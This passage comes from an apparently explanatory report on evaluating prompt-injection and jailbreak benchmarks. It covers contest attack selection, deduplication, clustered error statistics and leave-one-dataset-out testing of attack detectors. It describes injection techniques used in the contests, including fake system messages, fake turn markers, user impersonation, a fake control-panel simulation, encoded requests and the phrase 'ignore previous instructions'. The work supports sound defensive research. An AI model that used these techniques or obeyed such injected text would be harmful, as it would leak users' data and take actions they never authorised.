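Gray Swan has held more rounds since the Arena, including those listed in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, but has published little about them. As of 1 December 2026, its *Latest News* had no results more recent than its March summary of the original Arena. Most public information about newer attack sets therefore comes from the companies whose models are tested on them.

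TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, using a test it had developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. The rates for the earlier Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%. The 0.5% for Opus 4.8 is not comparable with the 0.5% for Opus 4.5 in the Arena, because the Opus 4.8 rate comes from selected attacks and the Opus 4.5 rate from every live attempt.

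According to TechFeed, the new test replaced the benchmark from the Agent Red Teaming challenge because Claude models had come close to a perfect score on it. In 2025, ten attacks from that benchmark were enough to break most models on nearly every behaviour. A set of contest attacks can therefore lose most of its usefulness for testing the best models in little more than a year.

Other companies have continued to run both puzzles and agent contests. CrowdStrike's *Introducing "AI Unlocked"* (2026) announces a February game in which players coax secret phrases out of a chatbot, much as in Gandalf. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) announces an August contest, with $100,000 in prizes, in which players manipulate agents. The attackers can also be agents. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a competition between attacking and defending agents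 that produced 1,433 winning attacks. Testers should therefore check whether people or agents wrote a contest's attacks.

### Uneven skill and shifting effort

A few participants usually make most of the attempts in a competition. In the Arena, the 50 most active of the 464 participants made roughly 88% of the attempts and had a similar share of the successes. The overall success rate therefore mainly reflects those 50 people and the methods they preferred, and it may not show how ordinary users would fare.

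Contestants also reuse approaches that work, whether they invented them or learned them elsewhere. Four of the Arena's five most widely reusable templates each contain attacks from only one user. In LLMail-Inject's second round, the organisers blocked first-round attacks and close paraphrases of them to try to force contestants to find new ideas. They also published an anonymous team number with each submission, so a tester can count how many teams found a successful approach instead of how many times they sent it.

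When contestants reuse attacks, success rates depend on the order in which they attack the models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one trick works half the time on each of two equally vulnerable chatbots. Contestants make 990 failed attempts on the first chatbot before they discover the trick, then succeed in 5 of the next 10, for a success rate of 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%. They then use the trick on the second chatbot and succeed in 5 of 10 attempts, or 50%. The second looks a hundred times as vulnerable only because contestants reached it later. OpenAI's o3 joined the Agent Red Teaming challenge late, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it.

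The Arena reduced this problem by giving models random names, which stopped contestants from seeking out a model with a weak reputation. The first name on each person's list was also effectively random. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between that number and how often attacks on a model succeeded. But contestants could still switch models at any time, and they made 19,600 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro compared with 12,000 against Opus 4.5. Successes against Gemini and two other models began to rise faster after several thousand attempts, perhaps because contestants had found a strategy worth repeating. The order of the models stayed much the same throughout, which suggests that these effects changed the gaps between models more than their ranking.

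Agent Breaker went further by assigning each player at random to one of seven models for the whole game. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it prevents players from switching to an easier model, which a real attacker with several possible targets would do. Browser resets may still have let some players start again.

### Choosing 210 attacks from 194,331

Bazinska and colleagues used the game Agent Breaker to build b³, a benchmark for the language models inside agents. The game had ten simulated applications. In one, players had to trick a travel planner into recommending a phishing link, and in another, a legal assistant into emailing protected witness information. The 947 players wrote 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 (5.6%) scored above 75 out of 100, the threshold for success.

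The researchers then selected attacks in three steps:

- They sent all 10,935 successful attacks to each of the seven models again.
- They averaged each attack's scores across the models and repetitions.
- They kept the seven best attacks for each of three defence levels in each application, which gives 7 × 3 × 10 = 210.

The final set of 210 attacks contains about one in fifty of the successful attacks and one in a thousand of all those collected. The researchers withheld this set and published weaker attacks, to reduce misuse and make it harder for developers to train on the benchmark. Each attack is scored from 0 to 1 and can earn partial credit, for example by extracting half of a secret text, so the average scores are not success rates. The withheld attacks average 0.56 and the published ones 0.18, so a low score on the public attacks does not show that a model would do equally well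 against the withheld ones.

Some of the gap between 0.56 and 0.18 may be luck. When researchers choose the highest scorers from thousands of attacks, they include some that did unusually well in the rerun by chance. Averaging over seven models and several repetitions reduces this effect, but averaging over models also favours attacks that work on many of them. An attack that always succeeds against one model and never against the other six would average only 0.14, so the benchmark may miss weaknesses specific to one model.

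Bazinska and colleagues tested whether their selection of attacks affected the ranking of models. The order stayed mostly the same when they used three times as many attacks or chose an equal number from each original target. It did not change when they scored each model without the attacks players had written against it. Lowering the quality of the attacks had a larger effect. The researchers had a language model adapt the attacks to ten new applications and then back to the original ones, which weakened them. The resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.57 with the original, and about one random ranking in ten would match the original at least as well. Selection thus affected the size of the scores more than the order of the models, as long as the attacks remained strong.

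Gray Swan's contests select attacks by quota instead of keeping the best ones overall. The Agent Red Teaming benchmark has up to five attacks for each pairing of behaviour and model, after a stricter judge removed doubtful successes. If all 22 models supplied attacks for all 44 behaviours, the maximum would be 4,840 attacks; the benchmark has 4,700. Almost every pairing therefore contributes the same number of attacks, whether contestants broke that model easily or only after a long search.

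The table compares what happened to the attempts in each contest.

| Contest | What counted as a win | Attempts | What the organisers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | Model prints a set phrase | Over 600,000 | Successes and failures, published |
| Gandalf experiment | Player enters the password | 279,675 | Nearly everything, published |
| LLMail-Inject | Undetected email makes the assistant send a set message | 461,640 | All 208,095 different prompts, published |
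| Agent Red Teaming | Agent breaks a rule of its deployment | 1.8 million | 4,700 successes, for a private leaderboard |
| Agent Breaker | Score above 75 on the application's task | 194,331 different attacks | Best 210 withheld, weaker ones published |
| The Arena | Harmful action, usually concealed | 271,588 | 2,679 successes, of which 95 are public |

Chloe's 35% success rate also depends on which attempts she replayed. Suppose contestants had made 10,000 attempts on the older chatbot, and her 200 attacks were the ones that succeeded. If she had replayed all 10,000 on the new chatbot, and the old failures had failed again, her 70 successes would have given a rate of 0.7%.

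### Are game attacks too unlike real ones?

Le and colleagues objected in March 2026 that a filter may learn the style of puzzle contests and miss real attacks. This is plausible for a filter that looks for phrases like "ignore previous instructions". Pfister and colleagues also acknowledge that their findings come from the narrow task of extracting a password.

But Le and colleagues did not test their claim. They evaluated detectors on 159 attacks against public service chatbots in Singapore. They generated these attacks automatically with PAIR, so the attacks are not a sample of real data theft either. One widely used detector caught only 16% of them. To support their claim, Le and colleagues would also have needed to show that the same detector catches many more of the attacks from HackAPrompt or Tensor Trust.

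Contests with realistic agent tasks offer a partial answer, because contestants have to make the agent do something a thief would want. Some winning emails in LLMail-Inject read like ordinary office mail. One is a chatty note from a supposed colleague who urgently needs a confirmation sent and promises pizza and beer in return. Others are as artificial as attacks written for a puzzle. The top teams often inserted the special markers that separate speakers' turns in a model's input, so that their text would look like a new request from the user.

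The Arena produced a similar mixture. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label the strategies in every attempt, averaging about four labels each. Around half of the attempts gave a seemingly valid reason for the harmful action, and 41% impersonated the user or someone in authority. But 30% contained a fake system message, and 21% contained fake markup that seemed to end one part of the input and begin another. Attacks on realistic tasks can therefore look artificial. They can still be realistic, since a real thief could also use fake markup.

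Abdelnabi and colleagues provide the best evidence that attacks from a realistic contest reveal weaknesses that other tests miss. They replayed LLMail-Inject attacks on models that were not in the contest. The attacks succeeded 32% of the time on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, and 22.8% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5. On older benchmarks built from templates, the rates had been under 5% for SecAlign and at most 0.2% for GPT-5 on agent tasks.

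This comparison probably overstates the advantage of human-written attacks. Fewer than 1% of the contest's submissions met every condition, so success rates this high suggest the researchers mainly replayed attacks that had already worked on some model. The template benchmarks did not select their attacks this way. The replay also counted any unauthorised use of the tool as a success and did not require the email to evade a detector. A fairer comparison would select both sets of attacks by the same rule.

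The researchers also tested the attacks on other tasks and found that they still worked, but less often. On GPT-4o, the attacks succeeded 58% of the time on the original email task and 37% of the time when the same text reached a coding agent in a data file. When a language model rewrote the attacks for new goals, they succeeded 28% of the time at uploading a file to an attacker's server and 45% of the time at deleting calendar entries.

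In another test, GPT-5.4 wrote 500 new attacks based on a list of techniques that had succeeded in the contest. These worked 18% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. Nobody had selected the new attacks for success or revised them after a failure, so these rates avoid the selection problem in the replays. They show that the contestants' techniques still had some effect on newer models.

None of these tests compares contest attacks with attacks by real criminals. Many of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web tried to make a model produce rubbish, which is closer to making it output a set phrase, as in HackAPrompt, than to stealing a profit forecast. Attacks from a puzzle contest may therefore resemble common nuisance attacks fairly well but be a poor guide to rare, serious ones.

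Researchers could test the objection directly by taking successful attacks from the puzzle contests HackAPrompt and Gandalf, rewriting them to make LLMail-Inject's assistant send out the profit forecast, and running them beside an equal number of LLMail-Inject attacks rewritten in the same way. Both sets would need to have beaten models of similar strength. If the puzzle attacks did much worse, or if detectors caught many more of them, that would support Le and colleagues' claim. If the results were similar, the set phrase or password would matter less than the method contestants used to obtain it.

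## Counting how many different attacks a set contains

Chloe's 200 contest attacks might be 200 different ideas, or one contestant's trick repeated with a different novel title each time. Repeats give some tricks more weight than others in the success rate. They also make the test look larger, and its result more certain, than they really are.

### Similar in wording, behaviour or technique

Two attacks can be similar in wording, behaviour or technique, and the number of different attacks in a set depends on which of these you compare. "How does the novel end?" and "What happens to the heroine in the last chapter?" share few words but target the same behaviour. If a customer uses the same role-play script to ask about two different novels, the technique and most of the wording stay the same but the behaviour changes.

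Mazeika and colleagues count only behaviours. They treat a new phrasing of an old request as part of the attack method, though they accept that testing different phrasings can be very informative. A tester who keeps one phrasing per behaviour could miss the kind of weakness that Golchin and Wetter exposed by rewriting requests.

Techniques are harder to count because they have no natural boundaries. For the Arena, Dziemian and colleagues had a language model describe the strategies in each attempt, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. Software sorted these into nearly 1,000 clusters, which the researchers, with help from two more models, reduced to 27 strategies. Lin and colleagues use only four groups, based on whether a strategy exploits a model's habit of completing text, its training to follow instructions, its ability to generalise (to other languages, for example) or direct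 access to its parameters and settings. The same attacks could therefore count as nearly 1,000 techniques, 27 or four. Similarly, *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* assigns its six jailbreak wordings to five types, because two are role-play.

The right count depends on the question. Counting behaviours shows how many harms a set covers, and counting techniques shows how many ways around a defence it contains. Similar wording matters most when the defence is a filter that matches particular phrases.

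### Finding near-duplicates

A thorough check has six steps:

1. Remove exact copies, but record how many there were of each text.
2. Decode any encoded text and, where possible, separate each request from the template around it.
3. Use an embedding model to turn each text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
4. Choose several similarity thresholds and group the texts into clusters at each one.
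5. Read samples from the clusters, as well as pairs that fall just below each threshold.
6. Report the number of clusters and the success rate at every threshold.

The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings, u and v, is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Identical texts score 1, and unrelated texts usually score much lower. A threshold such as 0.9 has no fixed meaning, because two embedding models can give the same pair of texts different scores. Embedding models accept only a limited length of text. Golchin and Wetter set the limit at 512 tokens, or word fragments, which is ample for one-sentence requests. If a long jailbreak puts its request after the template, a limit like this could cut off the request, and attacks that share a template but have different aims would look identical.

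The number of clusters also depends on the clustering rule. Suppose requests A and B have a similarity of 0.92, as do B and C, but A and C have a similarity of only 0.85. With a threshold of 0.9, a rule that joins requests through chains of similar pairs puts all three in one cluster. A rule that requires every pair in a cluster to pass the threshold gives two clusters, and B could go in either. Dziemian and colleagues used the chain rule, which can join quite different attacks through a series of small changes. The stricter rule avoids this but may split a family of close variants.

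Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026), in *PHANTOM*, used the stricter rule to check a set of 47,524 attacks on models that read images as well as text. They kept one prompt from each cluster as its representative and counted the rest as redundant:

Redundancy = 100% × Σₖ max(|Cₖ| − 1, 0) / N

Here |Cₖ| is the number of prompts in cluster k and N is the total number of prompts. If 40 of 100 prompts are copies of one request and the other 60 are all different, 39 prompts are redundant, so the redundancy is 39%.

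Reporting several thresholds helps distinguish close copies from loose resemblances. In *PHANTOM*, the redundancy of IDEATOR, a method in which an attacker model writes prompts over several turns, fell from 1.76% at a threshold of 0.80 to 0.22% at 0.90, so most of its redundant prompts were only loosely alike. For attacks the researchers developed against the model Qwen3.5-27B, redundancy fell only from 12.86% to 12.55%, which suggests that nearly all the redundant prompts were close copies.

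Encoded attacks need separate treatment. Two of the methods in *PHANTOM* hide the harmful request in an image and add a standard text prompt with instructions for reading it. Comparing only the text would give similarities of about 100%, even when one image contains a request for malware and another a request for a forged document. These two methods supply 21,550 of the attacks, or 45% of the set, so including them in a text comparison would have made the set look far more repetitive than it is. Text comparison can also make a set look more varied than it is, because the same request in Base64 and in Morse code may look like two unrelated texts until they are decoded.

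Reading samples is the only way to find out whether a threshold makes sense. When Gallivanone and colleagues cleaned their list of harmful requests, a threshold of 0.80 often grouped requests with different aims, so they settled on 0.90 to avoid throwing away useful material.

### How repetitive the public sets are

AdvBench contains 520 requests, but Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviours after using software and manual checks to merge requests with the same aim. By the same method, they found 99 behaviours in the 2023 contest set that they drew on for their own set, HarmBench, and 390 in the forbidden questions that Shen and colleagues had collected. They made the comparison to show that HarmBench was broader, and counted all 510 of its behaviours as unique. Deciding whether two requests have the same aim takes judgement, so another team might not count exactly 58 in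 AdvBench.

An independent analysis by Golchin and Wetter found heavy repetition in AdvBench. They embedded each request and looked for others similar to it. At a similarity threshold of 0.99, more than 11% of the requests had a near-duplicate, and at 0.95 more than 45% did. At 0.85, only about 11% had no near-duplicate, compared with nearly 94% in a same-sized sample from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

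That 11% is about 57 requests with no close neighbour. It doesn't confirm the count of 58 behaviours, because it leaves out the clusters formed by the other 463 requests. The total number of clusters at 0.85 must therefore be higher than 57. For their experiments, Golchin and Wetter used a threshold of 0.90 and kept one request from each cluster, which left 207. AdvBench therefore has 520 different texts, 207 clusters of similar wording or 58 behaviours, depending on the method.

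School mathematics is an imperfect comparison because GSM8K problems tell short stories with different people and objects, while AdvBench requests are single sentences that often begin alike. Some of the difference may therefore come from the form of the texts. *PHANTOM* is a better check because it used the same embedding model on other harmful requests. It pooled about 8,060 requests from four earlier benchmarks and a new category of its own, then removed near-duplicates at the 0.90 threshold. This left 7,826 requests, a loss of about 3%, whereas Golchin and Wetter lost 60% of AdvBench at the same threshold. Some of the earlier benchmarks may already have been free of duplicates, but the gap is too large to be explained by harmful requests all sounding alike.

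HarmBench is much less repetitive than AdvBench. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, 16% of its 200 standard behaviours had a near-duplicate, compared with 3.5% of a sample of 200 mathematics problems. At 0.90, Golchin and Wetter found no HarmBench behaviours to remove. Duplicate shares are comparable only between sets of similar size, because each item in a larger set has more chances to resemble another. In a sample of 520 mathematics problems, about 6% had a near-duplicate at 0.85, nearly twice the share in the sample of 200.

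Size is especially easy to confuse with variety in very large collections. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on prompt security, combines 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. Since many public sets contain prompts copied from one another, a tester should check such a collection for duplicates before treating each prompt as a new attack. The collection's labels for each prompt's source and tactic give a tester a starting point for grouping the prompts.

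### One trick in 21 scenarios

Contest participants tend to reuse attacks that work. Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates from the Arena by comparing MD5 hashes, short fingerprints calculated from each text. This catches only exact copies, since changing a single comma changes the fingerprint. They also removed a copy only if it had been sent to the same model for the same behaviour, so the same text can appear many times among the 271,588 attempts. The researchers knew that some participants had used a single strategy repeatedly, but left those attempts in because they saw no clearly correct way to remove them.

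The researchers then looked for reusable templates by embedding the successful attacks and linking those with a similarity above 0.8. The largest cluster they reported contains 63 attacks, all from one participant, with an average similarity of 0.92. Each presents the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel. The attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

The 63 attacks are slightly different wordings of one technique, aimed at 21 behaviours. All 63 are useful for studying how widely a single template can work, but they count as only one of the ideas the contest produced.

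The researchers reported five such clusters, with 117 attacks in total. They looked only for clusters that covered at least three scenarios, so the total doesn't include all the repetition in the Arena. For example, if a participant sent 100 small variations of an attack in one scenario, they would not be counted.

### How copies move the success rate

Suppose Anna tests a chatbot with 100 prompts. Forty are copies of one request, which the chatbot refuses every time. Of the other 60, which are all different, 12 succeed. The raw success rate is 12%. If the 40 copies count as one prompt, the rate is 12 in 61, or 19.7%, so the copies made the chatbot look safer.

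Copies of a successful attack raise the raw rate instead. If the chatbot had complied with the repeated request every time, the raw rate would have been 52 in 100, or 52%. Counting the copies once gives 13 in 61, or 21.3%. The chatbot's response to that single request changes the raw rate by 40 percentage points, but changes the rate that counts it once by less than two.

Near-duplicates don't always produce the same result, so a tester needs a rule for clusters in which some attacks succeed and others fail. One option is to calculate the success rate within each cluster and then average over the clusters:

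cluster-weighted ASR = (1/K) Σₖ (sₖ / nₖ)

K is the number of clusters, nₖ is the number of attacks in cluster k, and sₖ is how many of them succeeded. Suppose that 60 of Chloe's 200 attacks are variations on one template, and 50 of these succeed. The other 140 are all different from one another, and 20 of them succeed. Her raw success rate is 70/200, or 35%. The template counts as one cluster and each of the other attacks as its own, which makes 141 clusters. The template contributes 50/60, or 0.83, to the sum, so the cluster-weighted rate is 20.83/141, or about 15%.

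Choosing one attack at random from each cluster gives the same result on average, but with more noise. Counting a cluster as a success if any of its attacks worked would favour large clusters, because they contain more attacks that could work.

Golchin and Wetter argue that duplicates make models look safer on AdvBench. This follows only if models refuse the repeated requests more often than the rest. Their main experiments use the 207 remaining requests, so they do not show whether the duplicates had raised or lowered the score, or by how much. Golchin and Wetter also warn about small samples, which is easier to support. If AdvBench's 58 behaviours were equally common, a random sample of 50 requests would cover only about 35 behaviours.

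### How copies make a result look too certain

Repeats also make a test less informative. Suppose n attacks fall into clusters of m attacks each, and let ρ be the correlation between the results of two attacks in the same cluster. If ρ is 0, knowing one result doesn't help predict the other, while at 1 the two results are always the same.

Let σ² be the variance of a single result. The variance of the total number of successes is nσ², plus ρσ² for every ordered pair of attacks in the same cluster. Each attack has m − 1 partners, so there are n(m − 1) such pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the success rate:

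Var(ASR) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, takes from Kish's work on survey sampling. Dividing n by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attacks that would give an equally precise result:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

AdvBench's 520 requests cover 58 behaviours, or about 9 requests per behaviour if the behaviours are equally common. If outcomes for requests within the same behaviour have a correlation of 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, the design effect is 1 + 7.97 × 0.5, or about 4.98. The 520 requests then provide as much information as about 104 independent ones (520/4.98). For a measured success rate of 10%, the margin of error grows from about 2.6 percentage points to 5.8.

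Adding more rewordings would barely increase the effective sample size, and adding a few new behaviours would increase it more. As clusters grow, the effective sample size approaches the number of clusters divided by ρ, which for AdvBench is 58/0.5 = 116. AdvBench is already close to that limit, so even a million new phrasings of the same 58 behaviours would add the equivalent of only about 12 independent requests.

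The difference is most important when every attack fails. Suppose the true success rate is p and the attacks are independent. The chance of seeing no successes in n attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The bound is 3/520, or about 0.6%, with 520 independent requests, but 3/104, or about 2.9%, with an effective sample size of 104. A developer who ignored the repetition would claim a bound five times too low.

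Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 prompts are enough to give a model with a 1% harm rate less than a 5% chance of being wrongly cleared, and notes that AdvBench has more than that. The calculation assumes approximately independent trials. The model would have about a 0.5% chance of passing 520 such trials without a failure, and a 35% chance with 104.

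The effective sample size gives only an approximation here, because the design effect describes how much an average varies, not how often a test has no successes. A tester also can't estimate ρ from a test with no successes, since all the results are the same. A cautious tester can report the whole range, from 0.6% if the requests are independent to 3/58, or about 5%, if requests for the same behaviour always give the same result.

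When some attacks succeed, a tester can calculate the uncertainty from the results without guessing ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. If sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and s̄ is the average, then

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different attacks in the same cluster. The error grows when attacks in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, because most of the products are positive, but it barely changes when their results are unrelated, because the products roughly cancel. Miller calculated both errors for Anthropic models on three ordinary benchmarks. The clustered error was 1.1 times the unclustered error on one reading test, 1.9 times on a set of math problems translated into many languages, and 3.05 times on another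 reading test with many questions per passage. The effective sample size falls with the square of this ratio, so the questions in that last test provided about a ninth as much information as the same number of independent questions.

The same method applies when a tester compares two chatbots on the same attacks. Miller advises taking the difference between the two results for each attack and applying the clustering to those differences. This is usually more precise than treating the two success rates separately, because the same attacks tend to succeed against both chatbots.

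Repeated replies to the same prompt also need clustering. If Ben sends each prompt five times, he has five measurements of each prompt, and Miller recommends averaging them before calculating the error. The main results file for *SoK* has 166,200 records, which come from running 1,662 combinations of model, attack and defence on the same 100 prompts. The large total allows many comparisons but does not make any one combination's success rate more certain.

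Clustered errors are easy to calculate with software such as the Python library that *evalci* (2026) describes, but *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters, below which the calculated error tends to be too small. AdvBench's 58 behaviours are just above that minimum, but Ben's four encoding templates are far too few. *Position* (2025), a paper on small evaluations, tested several methods on simulated clustered data. Only a Bayesian model that took account of the clusters gave, at every sample size, intervals that contained the true value as often as they should. The clustered formula also fails when no attack succeeds, because every result equals the average and the calculated error is therefore zero. The upper bound above is more useful in that case.

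Miller suggests reporting the number of clusters beside the number of questions. Writing "no successes in 520 requests covering 58 behaviours" instead of "no successes in 520 requests" adds only a few words, and it would warn readers not to treat the requests as 520 separate pieces of evidence.

### When duplicates should stay

A success rate should include duplicates when it is meant to reflect how often attackers use each attack. Suppose 100 customers try to get an ending. Forty of them paste in the same trick from the internet, which always fails, and 12 of the other 60 succeed. The right estimate for the next customer is then 12%. Counting the trick once would give 12 successes in 61 attacks, or 19.7%, which is too high. Most injections on the web come from a few dozen templates, so a test that represents ordinary web traffic should give those templates more weight.

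Kaur makes a similar point by requiring that test inputs represent the conditions in which people will use the system. But the number of copies of an attack in a dataset is evidence about real traffic only if someone sampled that traffic. A language model wrote many similar requests for AdvBench, and a single Arena participant kept using one attack, which produced 63 versions of it. These repetitions don't show how often a customer would try the same thing.

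How the copies entered the dataset also determines whether they count as independent evidence. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that the need for clustered standard errors depends on how researchers drew their sample, not just on whether the results are correlated. If 40 randomly chosen customers each sent the same prompt, the tester has 40 separate observations of what customers do, but if one customer sent it 40 times, the tester has observed only one customer and should cluster by customer.

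A tester who knows how often each attack occurs in real traffic doesn't need to run every copy. The tester can keep one version of each attack, send it several times to allow for randomness in the replies, and multiply its success rate by its share of the traffic. The sum of these products is the success rate for ordinary traffic. The unweighted average of the success rates is the rate per distinct attack, so the tester can report both.

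## Testing attack detectors on sources they were not trained on

Even after duplicates are removed, the items in a dataset can have features in common. Chloe's 200 contest attacks could all be different and still share a layout, a typical length or a way of opening. These shared features matter most when a developer uses the attacks to train a detector, a classifier that checks whether an input is an attack before the model processes it. (In garak, "detector" means a judge that scores replies.) Detectors are one kind of guardrail, a general name for safeguards around a model.

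### How a detector learns the dataset instead of the attack

Suppose the bookshop trains a detector on Chloe's 200 attacks and 200 emails from customers. Every email opens with "Dear", and none of the attacks do. A rule that flags any text without "Dear" would sort all 400 correctly. If the developer held out a random fifth of the texts for testing, the rule would score 100% on those too, because they come from the same two sources. In the shop's live chat, the rule would flag "Do you have this in paperback?" and pass any attack that opened with "Dear".

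If each source in the training data contains only attacks or only harmless texts, a detector can tell the two apart using any feature that identifies the source. Researchers often build training data this way, by combining collections of attacks with collections of ordinary questions or emails.

Mixing data sources can also make a detector unreliable. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) trained a detector on short prompts, some malicious and some harmless, and then ran it on longer documents. It flagged nearly every harmless document. Biswas concluded that it was detecting the kind of text rather than injection, and stopped using it.

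Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers to separate harmful requests, such as those in AdvBench, from ordinary instructions. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers had sorted at least 98.6% of the original texts correctly, but they still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench requests, the classifiers accepted 83% to 100% of them. Some replacements were in awkward English, which the rewording would also have fixed, but the size of the change suggests that the classifiers relied heavily on phrasing.

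### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Five-fold cross-validation, a standard way to test a classifier, can't reveal this problem. The developer shuffles all the texts, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been the test set. Texts from each source end up in both training and testing, so a clue to the source is equally useful in both.

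Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing divides the data by source instead:

1. List the sources and merge any that are really the same.
2. Set one source aside completely.
3. Train a detector on all the others, and use only those to choose its settings and its threshold, the score above which it flags a text.
4. Test the detector on the source that was set aside.
5. Repeat with a new detector until each source has been left out once.

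For a source Dᵢ, the result is

LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where f₋ᵢ is the detector trained on every source except Dᵢ, and M is the chosen measure, such as recall (the share of attacks flagged).

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing to 18 public datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. Merging two sets of password-game prompts left 17 sources, of which six were entirely malicious, five entirely benign and six mixed. Fomin fed each text to an open-weight language model, recorded the model's internal activations and trained a simple classifier on them.

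The main measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model supplying the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
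| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of pairs in which the harmless text outscored the attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points for the four models, although the rounded figures for the smallest model differ by 16.9. The official test portions that come with six of the datasets did not expose the problem. The AUC on them was 0.997 because their texts come from the same sources as the training data.

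Part of the drop may come from pooling. Each LODO figure combines scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and a classifier whose scores all run high or low can reduce the pooled AUC even if it ranks the texts in its held-out source well. The best threshold varied from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. This variation is still a problem for developers, who have to choose a threshold before they see the traffic.

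The effect on harmless texts was also large. One benign source was a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. The Llama-based classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of the Enron emails in the test when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none.

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset each text came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using activations that another program had separated into more interpretable features, and 89.1% of the time using the plain activations. Guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. The activations therefore contain many clues to the source, but it is harder to show how much the detectors depend on them. Of the 50 most influential features in one detector, 14 lost at least half their weight when Fomin left out a particular dataset. Removing those 14 hardly changed the results, so Fomin does not claim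 that they cause the gap. One-class sources do not explain the whole gap either, because accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 points on five of the mixed datasets.

### Does the type of source matter?

The table shows recall on five attack-only sources, each left out of training in turn. The larger model's recall on LLMail-Inject is based on only 299 attacks.

| Source left out | Type | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
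|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Curated requests | 90.8% | 98.5% |
| HarmBench | Curated requests | 42.8% | 51.7% |
| InjecAgent | Curated injections | 98.9% | 64.8% |
| LLMail-Inject | Contest | 71.4% | 61.5% |
| Mosscap | Password game | 79.4% | 94.6% |

These results do not support a general rule that detectors handle contest attacks better or worse than curated ones. On the smaller model, the curated sets had both the highest and the lowest recall, with the contest and the game in between. Recall on a single source also varied with the model, as on InjecAgent, where it was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B but 0% with Qwen-3.5-2B. With Llama-3.1-8B, taking the activations from the end of the whole prompt instead of the end of the user's message raised recall on HarmBench to 65.0% and cut it on LLMail-Inject to 29.1%. The study did not include any testing framework's set of probes.

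In every Llama configuration that Fomin reports, the detectors caught far more of AdvBench than of HarmBench, though both sets are curated. HarmBench's 100 requests for copyrighted text sound less criminal than the rest, but they can't fully explain its low recall. If a detector had missed all 100 and caught the other 300, recall would still have been 75%.

HarmBench is not hard for every detector. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on JailbreakBench caught 398 of HarmBench's 400 requests. However, JailbreakBench took some of its requests from HarmBench, so the two sources are not independent.

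### Why the repairs failed

Fomin tried seven standard fixes, and none raised LODO accuracy by as much as one percentage point. Reweighting datasets, attack categories or classes either made no difference or reduced accuracy by up to a point. Training the classifier to discard information about the source raised accuracy by 0.4 points, but the effect on individual datasets varied widely between runs. Deleting the suspect features, which Fomin tried on Gemma, raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

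One repair removed the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguish the datasets. Overall accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while recall rose by 21.4 points on LLMail-Inject and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. This suggests that some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps identify attacks. For example, every InjecAgent attack arrives in a tool's response, which reveals the dataset but is also a useful sign that the text came from outside. Fomin considers the evidence consistent with this overlap but not proof of it, and did not try every possible setting.

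If the overlap is real, better training data may help more than correcting the classifier afterwards. Adding harmless tool responses with the same layout as the attacks would stop the layout from predicting the label, without hiding it from the detector.

### Other tests on unfamiliar datasets

In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared 15 guardrails across many public datasets. After removing duplicates, they trained four of the detectors on 18 datasets and tested them on held-out texts from those datasets and on nine other datasets.

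| Detector | Recall, familiar | Recall, new | Precision, familiar | Precision, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
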